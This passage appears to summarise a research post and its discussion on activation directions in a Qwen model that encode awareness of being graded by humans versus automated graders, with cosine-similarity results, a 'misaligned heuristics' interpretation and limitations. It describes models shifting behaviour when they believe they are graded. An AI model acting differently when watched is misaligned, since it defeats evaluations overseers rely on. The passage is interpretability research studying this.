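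The researchers later measured one direction for human graders and another for automated graders by comparing prompts that mentioned a grader with prompts that didn't. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. If they are equally long, the difference between them is about 0.63 times the length of either (√(2 − 2 × 0.8)). So the model seems to represent the two audiences with a large shared part, perhaps "someone is grading this", and a smaller part that distinguishes them. Some of the shared part may just reflect that prompts mentioning a grader had an extra sentence.

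The post's researchers think the direction probably shifts the model into a different persona that training has tied to the context. They don't think the model is working out what each grader wants, because an automated grader would have no reason to approve of killing a character in a story. One of them described the likely cause as a "bag of misaligned heuristics", which is close to the habit account. Another participant in the discussion cited the contrastive belief results as evidence that more deliberate awareness of graders also matters, and suggested repeating the tests on a model that reasons about graders more often than Qwen does.

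The study also covers only one fairly small model and mainly one direction, and its human evaluator doesn't match any realistic training setup. The evaluator is a rater rather than an ordinary reader, since the prompts never say that she wanted the answer for herself.

The commenter also measured something closer to a reader, by comparing prompts that said a human would later read the answer with prompts that said no human would. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of −0.23 with the direction towards automated grading, so it overlapped only slightly with the direction towards grading by a person instead of a script. The commenter did not steer the model with the reading direction, so its effect on what the model writes is unknown.
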